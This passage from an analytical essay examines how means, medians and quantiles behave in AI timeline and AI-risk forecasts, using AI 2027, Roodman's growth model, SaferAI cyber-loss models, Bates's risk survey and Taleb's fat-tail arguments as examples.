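| 6 to 16 (as published) | 10¹¹ | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 11 |
| 6 to 18 | 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 12 |
| 6 to 20 (without the cut) | 10¹³ | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 13 |
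| 4 to 16 | 10¹⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 9 to 15 (the earlier note) | 10¹² | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 12 |

Raising the upper limit from 16 to 18 orders of magnitude multiplies the median gain by 10 and the mean gain by 83. If the number of orders of magnitude is log-uniform instead, as the paper's overview suggests, the same change multiplies the median gain by 4 and the mean gain by about 80, while the mean number of orders of magnitude rises only from 10.2 to 10.9. Cutting 14 to 10 because it seemed too high lowered the mean gain by a factor of about 7,000.

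With the published range, the highest tenth of limits accounts for 90% of the mean gain. The mean is close to a fixed fraction of the largest value allowed, so it depends mostly on where the forecaster set the top of the range. Lowering the bottom of the range from 6 to 4 reduces the mean by only 17%, but divides the median by ten. Which of two ranges is more optimistic can therefore depend on whether they are compared by median or mean. The earlier note's range has a higher median gain than the published one, but its mean gain is six times lower because its top is 15 instead of 16.

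The median moves a lot in these comparisons because changing one end stretches the whole range. If instead 99% of the probability stays within the published range and 1% is spread evenly between 16 and 18, the mean gain is six times higher but the median gain is only 12% higher.

### Why the scale matters for the mean

The mean looks extreme in one column of the table and moderate in another, although both columns describe the same distribution. If three runs have limits 6, 11 and 16 orders of magnitude away, the median is 11 on a log scale and 10¹¹ as a gain. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the runs, so the same run is in the middle on both scales, and a forecaster can convert the median from one scale to the other without error.

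Averaging the logarithms of gains gives a different result from averaging the gains themselves. For three runs with gains of 10⁶, 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶, the logarithms are evenly spaced and average 11, which corresponds to a gain of 10¹¹. The gains themselves average about 3.3 × 10¹⁵, or 15.5 orders of magnitude, because the first two are negligible next to the third. Converting an average of logarithms back into a gain gives the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean unless all the values are equal.

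The right scale to average on depends on what the forecaster cares about, so data about software can't settle the choice. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective computing power improves AI's capabilities by about as much as the last one did, which favours counting orders of magnitude. But someone interested in the size of the AI workforce needs something closer to the raw gain. The paper cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase might mean 1,000 times as many AIs, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

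Describing the limit as "6 to 16 years' worth of progress" implicitly puts the forecast on a log scale. The top of that range is less than three times the bottom in years, but ten billion times larger as an efficiency gain.

### A model with no limit

David Roodman left the ceiling out. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period the economy not only grew but grew faster as it got larger. For an economy of size Y, the model is

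dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

The first term is output reinvested in more people, capital and technology. B measures how strongly growth speeds up with size, and Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55. The second term is depreciation. The last term adds random shocks, such as plagues or early inventions. In that term, dW is a tiny random step and σ is the size of the shocks.

Without the shocks and depreciation, output is proportional to (T − t)^(−1/B), where T is a fixed date. Each time the remaining time halves, output rises about 3.5-fold, so it reaches infinity at T. Exponential growth, however fast, never reaches infinity at a finite date. With the shocks included, every simulated history has its own T. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a less technical account, shows 20 simulated histories that all start in 10,000 BCE. One explodes before 3000 BCE, and others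 have not exploded by 5000 CE.

Under Roodman's fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the chance that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable. The median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way.

Expected output in this model is infinite at every future date because some paths, however few, have already exploded by then. The median becomes infinite in 2047, when half the paths have exploded. Upper percentiles become infinite sooner; the 90th does so when a tenth of the paths have exploded. Switching to the median therefore only postpones the problem, here by less than 30 years. Davidson and Houlden's model would have a similar problem without its ceiling. In 58% of runs, progress within a single year would eventually be unlimited, so the median for the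 fastest year would also be infinite.

Adding a cap to Roodman's model would make expected output finite, but the modeller's choice of cap would almost entirely determine the result. If a tenth of the paths have exploded by some date, those paths add 100 times today's output to the mean when the cap is 1,000 times today's output, and 100,000 times when the cap is a million times. The mean grows in direct proportion to the cap here, whereas even a log-logistic mean grew only with the logarithm of the cap when the uncertain quantity was a date.

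An infinite mean doesn't always matter in practice, though. The mean explosion date in Roodman's model is also infinite, because the model allows a tiny chance that the explosion never happens. But if the wait is capped at a trillion years, that chance adds far less than a second to the mean. For output, the tail adds an enormous amount to the mean under any generous cap.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and could either collapse or grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI. The data also give reasons to doubt the predicted date. When he predicts each observation with the model fitted only to earlier data, actual growth is surprisingly fast in the 19th century and surprisingly slow since 1990.

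An older forecast of the same kind has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and predicted, apparently tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, largely because women in most of the world are having fewer children. The curve had fitted the past well, but no one could have predicted from it that growth would begin to slow within a decade.

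## What is the case for a median headline, and where does it fail?

In Roodman's model, median output also becomes infinite, a few decades after the mean. Medians work much better for arrival dates and durations. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. For human researchers working without that AI and with a fixed supply of computing power, their median was 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. Since a tenth of the probability lies beyond a million years, the mean is at least 100,000 years. With AI doing the research, their median was two months and their 90th percentile was more than 100 years, so the mean is more than ten years. A headline of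 "100,000 years" or "ten years" would give readers a poor idea of what Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

A median can also exist when the mean does not, and people who disagree only about the far tail can still agree on it. Suppose two forecasters give the same probabilities for every date up to 2050, including a 94% chance of AGI by then. One places the remaining 6% in the following fifty years, and the other assigns it to AGI never arriving. The first forecaster's mean is finite and the second's is infinite, but their medians are identical, so their disagreement doesn't affect a median headline.

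The median is also easy to interpret, because it is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival, and two people who disagree about it can bet at equal stakes. The chance of arrival before the mean date depends on the shape of the distribution, so a reader can't work it out from the mean alone. For the Automated Coder, that chance is 80% on the lognormal curve fitted to Lifland's December forecast and 74% on the Weibull curve.

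The 50% chance of reaching a milestone by the median date still depends on the forecast's conditions, such as the AI Futures Project's assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the milestone past that date should give it a 40% chance of arriving by the date, which is half of the remaining 80%.

### Absolute and squared error

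There is also a formal argument for the median, which is that it minimizes expected absolute error, the number of years by which a forecast is expected to miss. Moving a forecast one day later reduces the error by a day if the event happens after the new date, and adds a day if it happens by the old one. The move lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies later, so the expected error stops falling at the median.

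The mean is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error. Squaring makes a 20-year miss count four times as much as a 10-year miss, so remote outcomes pull the best forecast towards them. For the five arrival dates used at the start (2028, 2030, 2032, 2039 and 2101), forecasting the median, 2032, gives an average miss of 16.4 years, and forecasting the mean, 2046, gives an average miss of 22 years. The mean has the lower average squared error, at 770 compared with 966 for the median.

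Absolute error can compare forecasts even when the mean is infinite. Every forecast then has an infinite expected error, but the errors of two forecasts cannot differ by more than the forecasts themselves do. The expected difference in error is therefore finite, and by this comparison no other forecast does better than the median.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because it replaces the choice of statistic with a choice of score. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much the score matters, using a simulated asset whose value is skewed in the same direction as most AI forecasts. Each day the asset's median is less than half its mean. A "statistician" knows the process exactly and reports the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always reports 0.05, although the asset's long-run average value is 1. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lower average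 squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster who knows the process and reports the true median has a lower absolute error than either, at 0.86.

The statistician answered a different question from the one the scorer had in mind, but made no other mistake. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number must either say in advance how it will be scored or name the statistic they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams pointed out that if people ask only for a "best prediction", some forecasters will report their means and others their medians or modes. An AI forecast published as a year with no label has the same defect. Labelling the year a median fixes that, but labelling it a mean would too.

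### When the median is the fragile number

The median is insensitive to how far away the late outcomes are. It can be very sensitive to how many of them there are.

Suppose a forecaster thinks current methods will either lead to AGI soon or stall until someone invents a replacement. In the first case, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 2027 and 2030, and in the second, at any time between 2050 and 2090. The forecaster is unsure whether to give the first case a 52% or a 48% chance.

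| Chance of early arrival | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2027.6 | 2029.9 | 2081.7 | 2048.4 |
| 48% | 2027.6 | 2051.5 | 2082.3 | 2050.1 |

A change of four percentage points, too small to defend with evidence, moves the median by almost 22 years and the mean by 20 months. At exactly 50%, every date from 2030 to 2050 has half of the probability on each side, so any of them is a median. The density there is zero, so the median's influence function is unbounded. Its breakdown point is still one half, but that doesn't protect it here because the forecast is at that boundary.

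The mean is still sensitive to the tail in this example. If the late case runs to the year 3000 instead of 2090, the mean at 52% moves from 2048 to 2267, while the median stays at 2029.9.

Real forecasts rarely have an empty gap in the middle, but some put little probability there. According to the AI Futures Project's history of forecasts, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance in 2018 that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and raised it to 40% in early 2020. The project translates these answers into medians of roughly 2070 and 2050, so by this loose conversion, a rise of ten percentage points moved the median about twenty years earlier. The 2023 researchers' survey puts even less probability near its median. Its averaged curve for full automation of labour gains only about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and its median in 2116, and then slows. Lowering that curve by four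 points would delay the median by at least eight years.

In the shorter forecasts of 2026, small changes in probability don't move the median much. In August, Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 50% by January 2029 and, after the adjustment for overconfidence, 60% by January 2030. With ten points of probability in a single year, a four-point change moves the median by about five months. So the median is a stable headline when the forecaster expects the event within a few years, but much less stable when the probability is spread over a century, which is also when the mean is least reliable.

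### Medians do not add

Many AI forecasts are sums of stages. Adding the mean of each stage gives the mean of the total, whether or not the stages are related, but this doesn't generally work for medians.

Take two independent delays, each exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 years and therefore a median of 6.9. Adding the medians gives 13.9 years. But the chance that both delays are over by time t is

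1 − (1 + t/10) × exp(−t/10),

which is only 40% at 13.9 years and reaches 50% at 16.8. The reason is that a short delay can save at most 6.9 years compared with the median, while a long one can cost any amount, so good luck in one stage often fails to make up for bad luck in the other.

The gap widens with more stages. The medians of ten such delays add up to 69 years, but the median of their total is 97 years, and the chance of finishing within 69 is about one in six. Correlation between the delays narrows the gap. If they always run long or short together, the medians do add, and 13.9 years is correct for two of them. A forecaster who adds medians is therefore assuming, probably without meaning to, that the delays at every stage run long or short together.

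In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a superhuman coder in March 2027 and simulate three further stages. The median times are 0.3 years to a superhuman AI researcher, 0.3 years to a superintelligent one and 0.16 years to artificial superintelligence. These add up to nine months, which would mean December 2027, the month superintelligence arrives in their AI 2027 story. The median of their simulated runs is April 2028, or 13 months. Fewer than half of their own runs therefore reach superintelligence by December 2027, even though a story in which every stage takes a typical amount of time can easily sound like an even bet.

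Forecasters do take the shortcut. In April 2025 Lifland had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder and added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI. This is reasonable for a quick personal estimate, but it ignores the skew in the second stage, where the simulated 90th percentile for superintelligence was later than 2100. Halstead was more careful in August 2026. To get from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, Halstead kept the simulated runs whole, adjusted the length of the second stage within each run, and reweighted the runs to match a revised forecast for the first stage. Halstead then took the median of the resulting dates, so it reflects any link between the stages.

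Averaging medians fails in the same way as adding them. In the two-case example, the early case has a median of 2028.5 and the late case 2070. Weighting them at 52% and 48% gives 2048.4, more than eighteen years after the true median of the combined forecast. The AI Futures Project's August forecasts were weighted mixtures of three methods, but the methods gave such similar dates that this hardly mattered.

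### Runs with every input at its median

A forecaster who wants one clear storyline often sets every input to its median and runs the model once. The AI Futures Project does this "for ease of reasoning" when it compares its models, and the method is a sensible way to find out why two models differ. How close the resulting date is to the median forecast depends on the model.

If a model has one uncertain input and its output always rises or always falls with that input, the median input gives exactly the median output. Median inputs also give the median output when the output is a product of independent lognormal inputs, but not when it is a sum of skewed inputs, such as the two exponential delays.

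A headline computed from median inputs also fails when an input is a choice between different kinds of growth. AI 2027's time-horizon model, for example, split its runs 45%, 45% and 10% between superexponential, exponential and subexponential growth. With the other inputs at their medians, the model gives a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential curve. The exponential curve is the median when the three are ranked by speed, so strictly using median inputs gives September 2028. The full simulation that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 had a median of August 2027, thirteen months earlier.

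The choice of curve also affected how large the project's later revision appeared. The AI Futures Model gave December 2031 at median inputs, three and a quarter years later than one of the old dates and five years later than the other. The project chose to explain the five-year difference because the new model's median inputs also produce superexponential growth.

In other cases the distinction hardly matters. One of the simple extrapolations that Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026 puts the arrival of an AI that makes human researchers obsolete in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The two dates are close because the extrapolation covers less than a year and has few inputs.

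A reader can't tell from a date which kind of run produced it. Until early 2026, the project's website opened on the run with Lifland's median inputs, and four newspapers presented the resulting date as Kokotajlo's view. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, but the date on the opening screen is still not necessarily the median of his forecast.

### Insensitive, accurate and stable

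The case for the median shows only that it ignores the far tail, not that it is close to what happens or that it will look much the same next year. Defenders sometimes call the median more reliable, which could mean any of the three. Ignoring the tail and staying stable are not enough to make a headline useful, since a forecaster who answered "2032" every year, whatever the evidence, would do both.

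Medians have not been stable. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 that December, and it moved in both directions over the next two years. It changed partly because AI models did much better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than Lifland had expected. Lifland admits to having partly forgotten the reasons for the 2024 revisions. A median should move when new evidence arrives, so these changes don't count against it as a statistic, but readers shouldn't expect a median to last just because it is statistically robust.

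They also have not been especially accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies. Todd had also underestimated progress in a March 2025 article, which many readers had accused of repeating the industry's hype.

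A panel's median limits the influence of a few extreme forecasts, but it will still be wrong when most of the panel errs in the same direction, as happened here. The mean would not have reliably fixed this either, because it gives extra weight to the latest dates, and these forecasts were already too late.

### Planning for a single year

A more practical complaint is that a median year encourages people to treat it as a deadline. Suppose someone in the summer of 2026 was considering a safety project that would finish in January 2030 and would be useful only if it was ready before the Automated Coder. Halstead's August median was January 2029, so judged by the median alone, the project would finish a year too late. But Halstead also gave a 40% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2030. The chance that the project would be in time was 50% under Lifland's forecast and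 a little over 10% under Kokotajlo's. Dropping a valuable project because it misses the median date ignores the chance that it would still be in time. The opposite mistake is to treat the years before the median as safe, although half of the probability falls in them.

The usual reply is to print other quantiles next to the median, which has a good theoretical justification. Absolute error gives a year too early the same weight as a year too late. If each year of being caught unprepared is nine times as bad as each year of preparing too soon, the date to prepare for is the 10th percentile. Gneiting shows that every quantile is the best forecast under some weighting of early and late errors. In Lifland's August forecast, the 10th percentile was June 2027, two and a half years before the median. Readers who weight the two errors differently need different quantiles, and a forecaster who publishes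 several doesn't have to guess whose weighting to use.

Quantiles also expose much of the fragility in the two-case example. The 10th and 90th percentiles barely move when the probability of the early case goes from 52% to 48%, so a reader who sees them alongside the median can tell that the two forecasts are similar despite medians 22 years apart. The quantiles don't show that both forecasts rule out arrival between 2030 and 2050. To show that, the forecaster has to give the probability of arrival by fixed dates. In one version it is 52% by both 2030 and 2050, and in the other it is 48% by both dates, which makes the 20-year gap and the closeness of the two forecasts obvious.

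Percentile ranges don't solve the problems with combining forecasts, since the 10th and 90th percentiles of separate stages can't simply be added together, just as medians can't. Ranges also help only the readers who see them. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) stressed their uncertainty several times in *AI 2027*, and the supplements gave 80% intervals that were decades wide. Several newspapers still reported that the group had been confident about 2027. That was the group's most likely single year, and its medians were somewhat later. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the foreword to explain this.

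## Which decisions depend on the tail?

The standard rule in decision theory is to choose the action with the highest mean payoff. The mean of the forecast variable matters only when the payoff rises or falls in proportion to that variable, so a tail that dominates the mean arrival date may have almost no effect on a decision.

Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, illustrates the difference with a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets on a fall. If the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 20%, the prediction is usually right, but the bet on a fall gains 1.1% on average (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1).

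### A dollar on the day AI arrives

The three curves fitted to Lifland's December forecast have mean waits of 22 years, 29 years and infinity. Suppose an investor will receive one dollar on the day the Automated Coder arrives, and discounts future money at 5% a year, so that a dollar t years away is worth exp(−0.05t) dollars today. The investor should pay about 62 cents whichever curve is right, because the expected value today is 61.7 cents on the Weibull, 61.5 on the lognormal and 61.9 on the log-logistic.

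Each curve puts roughly 8% of its probability after 2100. A dollar paid in 2100 is worth exp(−0.05 × 74) dollars, or about 2.5 cents, today. That 8% therefore adds at most 0.08 × 2.5 = 0.2 cents to the value of the promise, if all the late arrivals come just after 2100, and nothing if they never come. Rearranging the probability after 2100 can change the promise's value by at most 0.2 cents, but it can make the mean date arbitrarily late.

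If a payoff always lies between 0 and 1, moving 8% of the probability can change its mean by at most 0.08 without discounting. Discounting at 1% a year lowers this limit to 0.038.

For a cost that continues until AI arrives, the tail's importance depends on the discount rate. If a government spends $1 million a year on a monitoring programme until the Automated Coder exists, the expected undiscounted cost is $22 million, $29 million or infinite, depending on the curve. At a 5% discount rate, the three figures are $7.7 million, $7.7 million and $7.6 million, because even a programme that ran forever would cost only $20 million in today's money. If the annual cost also grew by 5% a year, the growth would cancel the discounting, and the expected cost would again depend on the mean wait. The choice of discount rate is partly a judgement about how much the future matters, which evidence about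 AI can't settle.

### Preparing early and building slowly

Urgent preparation depends on the early tail. Suppose a precaution costs $15 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the Automated Coder arrived within 18 months, but would otherwise be useless. It is worth buying if the chance of such an early arrival is above 15%. Lifland's December forecast put that chance at 10%, so the precaution isn't worth buying. But the fitted curves, which match only Lifland's median and 90th percentile, give 19% for the log-logistic, 20% for the lognormal and 27% for the Weibull, so an analyst relying on any of them would buy it. For this decision, the analyst needs a good fit at the early end and can ignore the argument over which late tail is right.

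In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord makes a similar point about planning for the most likely period. In Ord's breakdown by US presidential term, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on all later terms. The most likely term therefore has only about a third of the probability. Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it.

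Ord's main example of slower work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that deadline. This calculation uses only the probability of arrival within five years, so moving Ord's 90th percentile from 100 years away to 1,000 would not change the book's value. A higher probability of arrival within five years would lower it, and someone who accepts the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues should value a five-year project much less than Ord does.

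The late tail matters again if a project keeps producing benefits until AI arrives. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages donations to effective charities. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members, and Ord cites this kind of compounding growth as a reason to start long projects. But if a project's value grows by a fixed percentage every year until AI arrives, its expected value is infinite under any heavy-tailed distribution of dates, because the value grows faster than the probability shrinks. Real organisations stop growing at some size, so the planner has to guess how large the project can get instead of how late AI can arrive.

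One commenter agreed with many of Ord's points but argued that most people should still focus on short timelines, because their work has more leverage if AI arrives early. The commenter reasoned that fewer people are working on the problem now, the world will have changed less, and early arrival is more dangerous. The commenter also expected work aimed at early arrival to stay fairly useful if AI came late, more useful than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI came early.

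In effect, the commenter weights each arrival date by its probability and by how much good the work would do. Suppose work does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years. If the chance of that is 20%, as Ord estimates, early arrival accounts for 43% of the work's total value. The commenter gave about 50% for full automation of AI research within five years, which would raise the share to 75%. Ord accepts that current work is worth more because it is neglected, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. The two disagree about the next decade, and neither argument depends on the shape of the tail after 2100.

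### When the payoff is the loss itself

An insurer that covers losses in full pays in proportion to their size, so it needs to know the mean loss. The median is a poor guide to the mean in the Pareto distribution, a simple power law. If the minimum loss is 1, the probability of a loss larger than x is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The median is 2^(1/α), and the mean is α/(α − 1) if α is above 1.

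| Tail exponent α | Median loss | 99th percentile | Mean loss | Share of the mean from the largest 1% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 | 22 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 66 | 11 | 66% |

Lowering the tail exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the median by less than a fifth but nearly quadruples the mean. At 1.1, an insurer that charged the median would collect 1.9 per claim and pay out 11 on average, even though 93% of claims would be smaller than 11. At an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite. If losses have a known ceiling, the mean is finite, and statisticians can estimate this "shadow mean" from a fitted tail.

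Insurers can also write the ceiling into the contract. With a limit of 100 per claim, expected payouts are 1.99, 2.8 and 4.7 for the three exponents, so the insurer's exposure to the tail is much smaller. Victims or the government bear the rest of the loss, which at an exponent of 1.1 is 6.3 of the expected 11. A regulator responsible for the total harm can't limit it by contract and needs the full mean.

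The chance of passing a threshold is not a substitute for that mean. Taleb compares the expected loss from events above a threshold K with K multiplied by the probability of exceeding it. As the threshold rises, the ratio between the two approaches 1 for thin tails and α/(α − 1) for power laws with tail exponent α. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster above its threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If the threshold were purely financial, multiplying would give $62 billion, the least the expected loss could be. The same 62% would be compatible with an expected loss of $124 billion or $682 billion if losses above the threshold followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 or 1.1, respectively.

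The probability of large events and the expected loss from them can even move in opposite directions. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains that a fatter tail can make large events rarer while increasing their total consequences. For example, if a lognormal loss has a mean of 1, raising σ from 1 to 2 without changing the mean lowers the chance of a loss above 2 from 11.6% to 8.9%. Someone who tracked only that probability would conclude that the danger had fallen, but the share of the expected loss that comes from such events rises from 42% to 74%.

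Thresholds work well when every failure does about the same amount of damage. US aviation rules require that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The rule can leave out the size of the loss because one aircraft carries a limited number of people. The damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks varies far more.

### Models of losses from AI

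SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, has published some of the most detailed models of such losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) defines risk as the frequency of attempts, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds, multiplied by the resulting harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this definition to nine kinds of cyberattack. It splits frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes per year, and expresses risk as expected annual economic damage.

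For one of the nine scenarios, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much each factor would change with AI that could pass tests of a given difficulty. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The team fitted distributions to the best guesses and confidence intervals, then combined them by Monte Carlo simulation. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success. They also disagreed more as the tests got harder. The language models' estimates had less uncertainty and usually showed smaller increases in the quantities, so their estimates of total risk were lower.

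Multiplying several uncertain quantities moves the mean away from the median. Suppose the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are independent and lognormal, each with a 90% interval from a tenth of its median to ten times its median. The mean of their product is 19 times its median. If an expert widens the damage interval to a factor of 100 each way, the mean rises to about 360 times the median, and the median doesn't change. Pooling experts' estimates doesn't remove the problem, because one estimate with a very heavy tail can determine most of the pooled mean.

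Comparisons of risk with and without AI depend less on the tail than total damage estimates do. If AI only raised the chance that an attack succeeds, expected damage would rise by the same percentage whatever the tail of damage per attack looked like, because the tail would affect both sides equally. In the SaferAI models, AI appears to raise all four factors, including damage, so the effect of the tail only partly cancels. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues offer such comparisons as a proof of concept and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. That advice is sound, because a wrong guess about the tail distorts the dollar totals most.

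The methodology paper gives examples of two kinds of result that are easy to confuse: the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds some dollar figure, and 90% confidence that *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. With a heavy tail, expected damage can exceed $1 billion even if actual damage stays far below that in most years. A company deciding how much cash to hold for an ordinary year needs the probability of exceeding a given amount, while a regulator comparing average harm with the cost of a rule needs the estimate of expected damage.

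In *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, Enríquez (2025) removes the tails of the simulated losses before estimating the worst annual loss. Value at risk is a quantile of losses, such as the annual loss that a company will exceed in only 5% of years. Enríquez simulates 1,000 years of attacks that corrupt the training data of a system for ranking people. The mean annual loss is $55,884, the 10th percentile is $30,743 and the 90th is $87,879. Enríquez calls the raw distribution "unstable" near its ends, discards everything outside those two percentiles, and takes the 95th percentile of what remains, $81,589, as the worst annual loss.

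The 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10 + 0.95 × 80). Losses would exceed the "worst" figure in about one simulated year in seven, not one in twenty. That figure is also lower than the 90th percentile Enríquez had already reported.

Trimming the output was also unnecessary in this model. Every input has a maximum, so no simulated year can cost more than $220,000, which is ten attacks, each costing $8,000 in lost productivity and $14,000 in fines and judgments. Any instability near the ends is simulation error, which more runs would fix. The main uncertainty is whether a fine could be far larger than $14,000, and trimming the output doesn't address it.

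### When the output is itself a probability

Unlike a loss, a probability is bounded, but its mean and median can still be far apart. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps that would lead to a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Each answer assumed that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. When asked for the overall risk directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

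Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing the answer to each of the six steps from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the six answers together. More than half of the forecasts were below 3%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 was about 9.6%, but Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds, which averages their logarithms. Bates concluded that "means are misleading" here and that we probably live in a low-risk world.

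The skew comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. A single low answer can make the product tiny, and high answers on other steps can't make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give an overall probability of 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise it.

For a bet, however, the arithmetic mean is the right number. A critic of the essay described a game in which a player wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. A bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a chance of about 9%, and a player who relied on it would turn the bet down.

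Mixing respondents' answers also lowered the result. Suppose one person gives 10% for every step and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Drawing each step's probability at random from the two people's answers gives an average of only 2.6%, because it treats a person's optimism about one step as unrelated to their optimism about the next. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17% instead of 9.6%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%.

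Averaging logarithms also gives a bounded quantity, such as a probability, a tail it did not have. If one of 42 people lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls by 28%. A forecaster would struggle to defend either estimate, and few decisions should depend on which one a single respondent picked.

Bates's better argument is that the spread matters when people can find out which case they are in. Bates's analogy is a house with a 10% chance of fire each year, where the risk is 50% if a bad electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Suppose a fire costs $100,000 and new wiring, which removes the risk, costs $8,000. A buyer who knows only the 10% figure should replace the wiring. A buyer who can learn the electrician's name should replace it only if the electrician was bad, which has about an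 18% chance. This lowers the expected cost for the year from $8,000 to about $2,300, so it is worth paying up to about $5,700 to learn the name.

The same reasoning supports research into whether AI risk is high or low, which Bates recommended to funders. But the spread makes this research valuable only if the research can tell which is true. Bates's spread comes from disagreement among survey respondents, and the survey doesn't show whether any study could resolve that disagreement.

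### The dispute over single-point forecasts

*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2022) makes a broader objection, arguing against any point forecast for such variables. It was written during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many research groups were publishing single figures for the pandemic's course. In a shorter piece, Taleb (2020) says that these forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, and that the critics who attacked them for missing were wrong too. He estimates that pandemic deaths have a tail exponent below 1, so the average of past pandemics never converges. Even with an exponent of about 1.13, estimating the mean as reliably as 30 observations do for a normal distribution would take 10¹⁴ observations. Taleb wants planners to study the tail instead, as Dutch engineers do when they design dams for the highest sea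 levels rather than the average.

This objection is strong against any single figure for expected losses from AI but weaker against forecasts of arrival dates, because some uses of those forecasts depend little on the tail. The log-logistic curve fitted to Lifland's forecast has a tail exponent of 0.996, which puts the arrival date among the variables Taleb calls "not forecastable". Yet a dollar paid on the day of arrival has an expected present value of 62 cents under that curve, about the same as under the other two.

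Taleb and his co-authors also attacked the forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which people estimate the chances of geopolitical events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, not to measure tails. The organisers chose events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening.

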